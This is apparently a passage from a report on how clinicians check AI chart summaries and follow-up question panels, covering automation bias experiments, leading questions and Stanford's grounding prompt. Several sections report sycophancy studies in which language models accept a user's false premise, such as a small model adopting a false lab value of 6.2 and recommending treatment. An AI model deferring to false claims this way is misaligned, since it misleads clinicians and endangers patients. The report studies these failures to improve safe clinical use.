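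The panel confirms 882 of the 900 true statements whatever the value of *r*. If it repeats 10% of the errors, 10 of its 892 confirmations are wrong, or about 1.1%. If it repeats 80%, 80 of its 962 confirmations are wrong, or about 8.3%.

| Share of errors the panel repeats (invented) | Wrong statements it confirms, out of 100 | Risk of error if the panel agrees | Risk of error if the panel disagrees |
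|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.1% | 83% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.4% | 74% |
| 80% | 80 | 8.3% | 53% |
| 98% | 98 | 10% | 10% |

The clinician sees the same "yes" in every row. In the first row, she has good reason to feel reassured. In the third, the risk is only slightly lower than the 10% it was before she asked. In the last, the panel confirms false statements as readily as true ones, so its "yes" does not change the risk.

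Disagreement between the panel and the summary is more useful than agreement, because even if the panel repeats 80% of the errors, more than half of the statements it disputes are wrong. A clinician should therefore always open the record when the panel contradicts the summary, but should not skip it just because the two agree. No hospital appears to have published the share of summary errors that its panel repeats, so we don't know which row is closest to real panels.

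### How leading questions affect the answer

The clinician can also repeat the summary's error in her follow-up question. If she types "He's been off apixaban since March, right?", she gives the model the mistake as a premise. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) distinguishes this from a user disputing a correct answer the model has already given. A model could handle one situation well and the other badly.

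The experiments by Lopez and colleagues more closely resemble the leading question. They gave 21 versions of eight models 61 published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, adding the list raised the share of runs in which at least three diagnoses matched the clinician's from 65.8% to 93.5%. Good lists helped, but when the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often. The drop averaged 5.4 percentage points and was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

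The effect may be smaller for chart questions, where a model can find the answer in the text. But the danger is similar, because the clinician may mistake a reply based on her own suggestion for an independent opinion.

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, tested chart questions with pressure after the first answer. A simulated user asked about a hospital record, then insisted on a false fact with growing force, first by contradicting the model and finally by citing a doctor named in the record. A small, 4-billion-parameter model gave in at some point in 570 of 600 such sequences. In one example, the record gave a lab value of 4.2 and the user claimed it was 6.2. The model accepted the false value and recommended treatment for it.

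Large recent models did far better. In a comparison on ten records, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never abandoned a correct answer when challenged, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so only occasionally. A clinician who disputes a correct answer from a panel built on such a model is therefore unlikely to change it. The risk is greater at hospitals that run a small model on their own servers.

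However, a model that resists wrong arguments may also resist correct ones. Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models about their diagnoses, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 54.3% of the time without extended reasoning and 93.8% of the time with the most reasoning. But the rate at which it gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. A doctor who rightly doubts a summary may therefore be unable to change such a model's answer by arguing with it.

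Tripathi and colleagues looked for the same problem in chart questions. They planted a wrong earlier answer in 100 conversations, then told two small models that the answer was incorrect and asked them to check the record again. Although both models had been modified to resist pressure, one never rejected what the record supported and the other did so only twice. This suggests that even small models can correct an error when they have the right information. However, the user had told them that the answer was wrong, which a doctor who only wants confirmation would not do.

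Tests of chart question-answering may miss the effect of leading questions. The question-writing instructions in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) forbid questions that presuppose the answer, such as asking what critical finding the doctors discovered. They allow "Was anything notable found on imaging?", which leaves open whether there was a finding. This rule is sensible for a test, because a leading question gives away part of the answer. But a high score on neutral questions does not show how a panel will respond when a doctor's question assumes what she already believes.

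### Questions that make a better check

The wording of a question can make the panel's answer less dependent on the summary. The doctor with the apixaban problem has several options.

| Question | What it asks the model to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "He's been off apixaban since March, right?" | Agree with the summary | The model accepts the premise |
| "Is he on a blood thinner?" | Give a verdict | The verdict rests on the same March note |
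| "Quote every entry about blood thinners, with date and author, newest first." | Show the evidence | The model misses or misquotes an entry |
| "Which entries conflict with his having stopped apixaban in March?" | Look for evidence against the summary | The model finds nothing because the April letter is not in its records |

Asking for quotations gives the doctor exact words and a date that she can look up in the chart. It also makes some errors easier to see, such as a care plan that the model inferred from scattered notes, for which there may be no sentence to quote. Putting the newest entries first directly tests for outdated information, one of the main real errors in Duke's audit. Asking for conflicts is useful because the model cannot answer by repeating the summary.

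No study seems to have compared these wordings on a real panel, but VeriFact offers some support for them. A single model, Llama 3.1 70B, both wrote and judged the summaries, yet it still caught mistakes in its own text, including the wrong reason for the breathing tube. This was possibly in part because the judge checked one statement at a time and was given facts retrieved for that statement. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts mattered more than any other setting, and that retrieving more usually brought the judge's labels closer to the clinicians' labels. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission. A narrow question that triggers a new, wide search is therefore likely to be a better check than a request to confirm the summary.

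The doctor can also keep her own opinion out of the question. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before giving one's own, at least with models that tend to agree with the user. They also tested adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models they tried, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading suggestions and kept the benefit of good ones. For a chart question, the simplest approach is probably to ask what the record contains before mentioning what is in the summary.

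A follow-up question, however it is worded, cannot retrieve a record that the panel does not have. If the April letter came from another organisation and the doctor had not loaded outside records, she would need to go back to ChatEHR's opening menu, start a new session that includes them, ask for the entries on blood thinners, and open the letter.

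## Automation bias in earlier clinical decision support

A well-worded question can bring the April letter to the screen, but the question helps only if the doctor reads the result and is still open to finding a mistake. Researchers have studied for decades how people stop checking when a machine helps them. Most of the medical research concerns clinical decision support, software that warns about a prescription, interprets a heart tracing or suggests a diagnosis.

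### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, such as an autopilot, and occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias occurs when a decision aid gives imperfect advice, and it leads to omission and commission errors. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both, because people are focused on something else when they should be checking the machine.

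A very reliable system can make automation bias worse. A doctor who has checked forty lines of AI summaries and found them all correct will expect the forty-first to be correct too, and she has other patients waiting. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. It also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental workload, but clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing the output less carefully.

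The attention account also helps explain why some people follow the automation even after opening all the information that shows it is wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The doctor in the example could open the April letter with the March date in mind and miss the sentence about restarting apixaban. Expertise does not fully protect against this, since Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners.

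The evidence that a heavy workload causes automation bias is less clear. Many researchers believed that the bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this belief against 40 studies, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where verification complexity was high, meaning that people had to do a lot of work to tell whether the automation was right. The difficulty of checking may therefore matter even for a doctor who is not busy. But few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

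### How much wrong advice increases errors

The best-known overall estimate, from a systematic review of 74 studies, is that wrong advice increased the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012; abstract reprinted in Ethical Psychology, 2026). This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would get 20 of 100 decisions wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with incorrect advice. The average covers very different tasks, and some of the experiments below found much larger effects.

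Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure as factors that influence automation bias. They say that training, making users accountable, and giving information instead of a recommendation may reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, say that training cannot prevent it.

### An experiment with prescribing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the most useful experiments for thinking about panels, because the participants could easily check the software. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients each. For each patient, the student read a short history and received a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

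In a third of the scenarios, the software warned about the dangerous drug. In another third, it warned about a safe drug but not the dangerous one. The rest had no alerts, and the students knew this. They could always open a drug reference inside the prescribing system. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
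|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |
| Opened the reference page for the dangerous drug | 47% | 44% | 15% |

Correct alerts helped students greatly. But when the software missed a dangerous drug, students were much more likely to prescribe it than when they had no software. They seem to have treated the missing alert as a sign that the drug was safe.

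The last row of the table comes from a later analysis that leaves out the same experiment's scenarios with interruptions. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the software's log to see which reference pages the students had opened. When the alerts were wrong, 83% of students who had not opened the page for the dangerous drug prescribed it, but so did 46% of those who had. Among students who opened the page for a safe drug that had triggered a false alert, 46% still withheld the drug.

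These comparisons can't show exactly how much the reference helped, because careful students may both open more pages and make fewer errors for other reasons. The 46% for the dangerous drug is also based on only 37 page views. Even so, the results are a problem for the hypothesis that panels help by making checking easier, because it assumes that a clinician who reaches the right note will notice the error. A dated letter saying that a cardiologist restarted apixaban is probably easier to understand than a page of drug information, which the reader has to apply to a particular patient. But the students' results suggest that a hospital should not count every opened note as a successful check.

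Neither longer drug lists nor interruptions increased the bias, so the experiment gave little support to the idea that heavy workloads cause it. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may not have been hard enough, since students working without alerts made about as many errors with short lists as with long ones. The half-finished orders on the screen may also have helped students resume after an interruption. In another analysis by the team, students who missed the dangerous drugs experienced lower mental load than those who caught them. They may have left the checking to the software, in which case their low effort was a sign of the bias. A hospital that measures only whether a panel makes work feel easier could mistake the bias for success.

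The participants were students with little experience of prescribing, and no real patient was at risk. Qualified doctors might check more, or they might check less because they are used to alerts.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

Experiments in medical imaging suggest that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers made up a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, for each image, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

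| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The table compares results under wrong advice with results under right advice, so some of the drop comes from losing a correct hint. The harm compared with working alone would be smaller.

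*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on ear infections and found a similar effect of experience. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means the AI is misleading clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The index fell steadily from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for those with at least 11 years of clinical work.

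Explanations did little to help clinicians recognise a bad model in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some saw predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased predictions reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead, but the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance.

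Similar errors have reached real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong advice from language models can also mislead doctors.

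### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians learn to distrust a faulty system once they see its results. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each of whom saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

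The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

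| | Treated, "high" group | Treated, "low" group | Rating, "high" group | Rating, "low" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally well for all | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them after 60 patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Only the first experiment measured trust, and in it the physicians who trusted the AI more did not follow the labels significantly more than the others. Asking clinicians whether they trust a panel may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will use it.

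The physicians' own choices may have kept them from noticing the problem. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they saw many recoveries after treatment but had little idea what would have happened without it. A clinician who opens the chart only when an AI answer looks odd has a similar problem, because she never learns how often the plausible answers are wrong. Feedback on chart answers is also usually much worse than in this experiment. For example, if a lumbar puncture goes well, the doctor may never find out that her patient was on apixaban.

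The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues urge caution in applying the findings to real decisions. They had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. The physicians also knew nothing else about the disease or the drug, so they may have had good reason to defer to the labels. The study also had no comparison group that saw labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not presented as coming from AI, so the problem may be with authoritative labels in general.

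### The case for relying on the system

Relying on a system that is usually right can be sensible. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that apparent complacency may often result from complex decision-making under uncertainty, in which people's use of the computer depends on the case, their skill and the computer's design. On this view, following a computer when it is wrong does not by itself show that someone was careless.

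The time needed for checking strengthens this argument. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed nearly two and a half minutes to check one claim. If one claim in fifty is wrong, a doctor who checks every claim will spend about two hours for each error she finds. It makes sense to skip a check when the time it takes outweighs the expected harm, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. The doctor can reasonably leave an old ankle sprain unchecked, but not a blood thinner just before a lumbar puncture, even if the summary is equally likely to be right about both.

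The prescribing experiment also shows how a system can cause serious errors and still do more good than harm. Without alerts, the students made about 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios, counting both dangerous drugs prescribed and safe drugs withheld. With correct alerts they made 13.6, and with wrong alerts 142.1, since each scenario offered two chances to go wrong. If the software gives correct alerts in a share *p* of scenarios, the expected number of errors per 100 scenarios is

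$$E(p)=13.6\,p+142.1\,(1-p)$$

Students would make about as many errors with the software as without it when *p* is about 0.67. When *p* is 0.95, they would make about 20 errors per 100 scenarios with the software, compared with 56.5 alone. About seven of those 20 would come from the five scenarios where the software failed. Better checking could prevent many of these seven errors while keeping the software's benefit.

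This simplified calculation gives equal weight to withholding a safe drug and prescribing a dangerous one, and assumes students would check just as much with software that was nearly always right. If people become less careful as reliability improves, the true benefit would be smaller. The students also missed half of the dangerous drugs on their own, so they had more to gain from alerts than an experienced prescriber would.

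Other experiments also found a net benefit. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional cases, saw advice that could be right or wrong, and could then change their answers. The advice improved 13.1% of decisions, but in 5.2% of cases clinicians changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one. In the ear infection experiment, the AI's positive influence also outweighed its negative influence at every level of experience.

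A net benefit is a good reason to keep a system, but a hospital can't tell from it whether clinicians are checking its output. The patients the system harms are also different from those it helps. For a panel, the relevant comparison is with clinicians who have the summary and the chart but no panel, and these experiments did not include any.

### What probably applies to panels

The summary resembles the older systems more than the panel does. Like an alert, it appears whether or not the clinician asks for it. A clinician may assume that a problem missing from the summary does not exist, just as the students seem to have assumed that a drug without an alert was safe.

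The effort of checking very probably matters for panels too. Few of the students given wrong alerts opened the relevant page, although it was easy to reach. Checking a panel answer can take longer, especially if the evidence is spread over several notes. A panel that takes clinicians directly to the right passage should therefore lead to more checking than one that gives only an answer, as long as they read the passage.

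The effect of reliability probably carries over to follow-up question panels as well. In the mammogram experiment, the first wrong suggestion came after ten correct ones, whereas a clinician using a good panel might see a hundred correct answers before a serious mistake. By then she may have stopped opening the notes, which would make errors harder to catch, although there would be fewer of them. Workload may also matter, because busy clinicians have less time to read the notes, but earlier research found mixed results, so this is less certain.

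It is much less clear whether clinicians rely on the panel more or less because they choose to open it. Goddard's doctoral thesis on automation bias lists whether advice appears automatically or only on request as one factor that may affect reliance. A clinician who asks a question has already noticed that she needs to know something, so she may read the answer more carefully than an alert that interrupts her. But she may have opened the panel because she had no time to read the chart.

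A panel with a grounding restriction also differs from earlier decision support in that it answers with facts from the chart. Goddard and colleagues' review lists giving information instead of a recommendation as a way to reduce automation bias. This is encouraging, because the clinician still has to decide what to do. But some facts leave her little to decide. If the panel shows that the patient stopped apixaban in March, she may take this as permission to go ahead with the lumbar puncture.

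An alert also gives a single verdict, while a panel usually answers in prose, which can mix one false statement with several true ones. The true statements may make the false one more believable. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Experience may protect clinicians less with chart questions than it did with mammograms. An expert radiologist can see from the image that the suggested rating is wrong, but even an expert cardiologist can't tell from the sentence about March whether there is also a letter from April. The patient's atrial fibrillation would still give the cardiologist a good reason to look for one.

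## How well clinicians catch errors in language-model drafts and advice

Several experiments since 2023 have tested whether clinicians notice errors in text written by a language model. Such text resembles a panel answer more than an alert or a mammogram rating does. The results vary widely. Primary care physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts in one simulation, while five of six emergency physicians removed an invented procedure in another. Clinicians seem to do best when they already know the facts of the case, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient she has never met rarely does. None of the experiments gave clinicians a panel for asking questions about the chart.

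### Wrong advice that physicians were free to ignore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. They could use conventional resources and choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. That choice is the one respect in which the trial resembles a follow-up question panel.

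Half of the physicians received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers intended the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and expected trained doctors to be able to identify them. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

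| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Gap after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These scores are averages across all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in reasoning scores there was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not have misled the others.

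The comparison group also had ChatGPT, but without planted errors, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice relative to error-free advice, not relative to working without AI. A physician could lose points because an error led her to drop a correct diagnosis, or because she was stuck and did not get the help that the comparison group got. The physicians did not record their own answers before seeing the advice, so these two effects cannot be separated, and RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

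Access to the AI probably helped overall. In a separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians in Pakistan who were trained to use AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. Even the physicians who received flawed advice in the error trial scored 73.3%, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases. In the Pakistan trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it. The physicians probably lost those points by not asking for good advice or not following it, which would be under-reliance.

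The training did not prevent the harm in the error trial, but we can't tell whether it reduced the harm, because all 44 physicians were trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of an additional safeguard.

### Flawed drafts that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues tested physicians on a more routine task in 2025. As PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* recounts, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

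- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

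Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore not proof that a physician reviewed the draft. A clinician using a follow-up question panel may likewise shorten or reword an answer and paste it into a note without checking whether it is true.

The simulation had no group that answered the messages without AI, so we don't know how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. A doctor writing her own reply might also have overlooked the blood clot. A doctor who knew the current vaccination guidance would have been much less likely to make the vaccination error herself, but the physicians who missed that error may not have known the guidance.

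*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots, by contrast, used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Clinicians may be more selective with real patients, but that would mostly lead them to reject drafts that looked bad. It would offer less protection against drafts like those in the simulation, which were dangerous because they looked acceptable.

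### Errors that remained after editing

Chart summaries are harder to check than replies to patients, because the evidence is spread across the record. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The stays lasted four to eight days. The patient's own clinicians wrote one summary, and an Epic tool drafted the other using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

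Ten residents, doctors in specialist training, edited both versions. For each patient, the resident read the chart for 10 minutes, then had three minutes to improve each version without being told who or what had written it. Eight senior physicians, also unaware of the source, then compared the edited versions. Two judged each pair, making 200 comparisons in total.

| | AI draft | Clinicians' text |
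|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that residents changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, by an automated measure | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Comparisons in which the edited version had fewer confabulations | 19 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

"Confabulations" here means hallucinated or otherwise wrong entries. The senior physicians saw no difference in 129 comparisons. They favoured the clinicians' text in 52, but found it only slightly better in 43 of those. They also rated the AI versions as more complete.

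The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because the drafts were better, because the residents checked them less, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody counted the confabulations before editing began. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes. Another is that the models of the time could not take in a whole hospital stay, so the tool summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need that workaround, and the drafts now link facts to their source notes.

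Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents did not know the patients and that 10 minutes with the chart may have been too little to detect subtle errors. The residents are therefore a good comparison for the doctor in the apixaban example, who also does not know the patient and has little time. With a panel, a resident could have asked for the dates of each treatment. Small and colleagues did not assess whether any of the remaining errors could have harmed a patient.

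Physicians did better in a study at a hospital in Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the drafts found only one confabulation, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

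This result is encouraging, but it covers only one error. Even for errors this plain, five out of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. The physicians also had an unusual advantage because they had recently written up the same case themselves. A doctor who had just written her own account of the patient's medications would probably also notice a wrong line about apixaban in a summary, but summaries are meant to save her that work.

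The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the 36 handwritten notes for those cases, and 21 left out the same item, so the missing facts were probably not very important. This comparison, which the other studies lacked, is useful because it shows what clinicians would have left out without AI. Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians had corrected the confabulation, but not whether they had filled in the omissions.

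More editing might not have improved the notes. Independent physicians rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The physicians who deleted the false mention of a splint may also have deleted true details elsewhere. A test of a panel should therefore count the correct statements that clinicians wrongly reject as well as the errors they catch.

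### Drafts can change what clinicians say

A draft can also influence clinicians when it contains no obvious error. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an early sign of this from a 2023 experiment in Boston. Six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

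The content changed along with the length. The drafts contained more education and advice on self-care than the oncologists' own replies, but less often included instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. Chen and colleagues concluded that physicians might be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

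Agreement between the oncologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. The advice patients get then depends less on which doctor answers, which is good for them if the draft is right. But if it is wrong, several doctors may make the same mistake, and a colleague who has read the same draft is less useful as a second opinion. The oncologists saw a risk of severe harm in 7.1% of their ratings of unedited drafts, mostly because the drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

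In the Seoul study, too, five of the six physicians produced edited notes that were closer in wording to the AI's draft than to the notes they had written by hand. This is partly because few people rewrite a sentence that is already acceptable.

Text that clinicians only read may influence them less than drafts they edit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. A panel is more like this chatbot than like a drafting tool if the clinician reads the answer and then writes her own note. But an overall comparison of notes could easily miss a few serious errors, because a single false statement, such as that a patient is off blood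 thinners, would hardly change a doctor's notes on average.

### What makes an error easier to catch

The four experiments most relevant to catching errors differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them.

| | What was wrong | What the clinicians had to check it against | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore | Planted errors in diagnostic advice | The case description and conventional resources | 75 minutes for six cases | Reasoning scores 14 points lower |
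| Biro and colleagues | Errors in four of 18 replies | The patient's message and their own medical knowledge | No published limit in the two accounts | Average physician missed two thirds |
| NYU Langone | Naturally occurring errors, often in the order of events | Ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart | Three minutes per text | More confabulations left in AI versions |
| Seoul | A splint and dressing that nobody had applied | A case they had already written up by hand | Median of 32 seconds per note | Five of six removed the error |

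Time pressure alone doesn't explain the pattern. The Seoul physicians typically finished a note in about half a minute, but the Lahore physicians had 12.5 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. Knowledge of the case seems to matter more. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians reviewing such notes can presumably compare them with what they remember of the conversation.

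How well clinicians catch errors also depends on the kind of error. They can check whether a patient has a splint by looking at the arm, but they have to know the guidelines to recognise outdated vaccination advice. Omissions are especially hard to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. A panel would give such reviewers quick access to the source, but it would help only with omissions they thought to ask about.

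Clinicians can miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. The child in the ketoacidosis message had textbook signs of the condition, yet only five of the 20 physicians flagged the draft. The draft gave them a plausible explanation for the symptoms, and they may have read the message with that explanation in mind.

The format of an answer may also affect how readily clinicians accept it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, physicians followed its top suggestion 80.0% of the time if it gave a list of possible diagnoses, and 30.6% of the time if it gave its standard answer. A list may suggest that the model has already considered the alternatives. Part of the gap could also reflect case difficulty, because the formats may have led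 to wrong answers on different cases. A panel answer that lists many medications from a patient's chart might likewise seem complete when one is missing.

No patient's care depended on the answers in any of the four experiments. Clinicians might be more careful in practice, but errors still reach patients' records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a model gave advice inside the record system. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final documentation. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk in their initial notes in 118 encounters. Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters, so they were not accepting whatever the model suggested.

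### Does it help that a panel is optional?

Wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered the Lahore physicians' scores even though they were free to ignore it. Optional use may still offer some protection. A group required to read the advice might have done even worse, but the trial had no such group.

Choice may not protect clinicians, partly because they tend to ask for help when they are unsure. A physician who is puzzled by a case has more reason to consult ChatGPT than one who recognises the disease, and is less able to spot a bad answer. The same could happen with a panel. The doctor who has treated a patient for years knows about the April letter and never asks about blood thinners, so the clinicians who do ask are mostly those who would not notice an out-of-date answer.

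A panel user has an advantage over the Lahore physicians because she can check most answers in the record, while they had to rely on medical judgement to reject a suggested diagnosis. If, like the doctor in the example, she opened the panel because of a specific doubt, she may also read the answer more critically than someone who only wants to save time.

A Lahore physician who skipped ChatGPT worked without AI, but a clinician who skips the panel has usually already read the AI summary. If the summary is wrong, skipping the panel does not protect her from the error, and she can correct it only by checking the chart.

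## Restricting answers to the patient's record

Some hospitals try to make panel answers safer by allowing the model to use only the patient's chart. This restriction makes invented facts and unrequested advice less likely. It does little about omissions or outdated entries, and it could make errors already in the chart harder to spot.

### How Stanford's restriction works

Stanford restricts ChatEHR's answers through its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the clinician's first question. Shah and colleagues published the prompt, which requires the model to answer "based solely on the notes provided for a single patient in your context", without making anything up or using outside knowledge. The model should also use the notes' medical terms and keep the original wording when quoting them.

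If the notes do not contain the answer, the model should not use assumptions or general medical knowledge instead. Its response should indicate that the information is missing or "might not be captured within the time horizon selected". It may then include related findings about the same patient.

Models sometimes fail to follow a prompt, and no model could follow this one literally. A model needs outside knowledge to read a chart, for example to recognise that Eliquis is a brand name for apixaban. The prompt also includes an instruction to interpret the patient's data, which usually takes medical knowledge.

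Software could enforce the restriction more strictly by deleting every claim that an AI judge cannot match to the chart. But most of the claims the judge flagged in Duke's small audit were true, so deleting them would have removed more true statements than errors.

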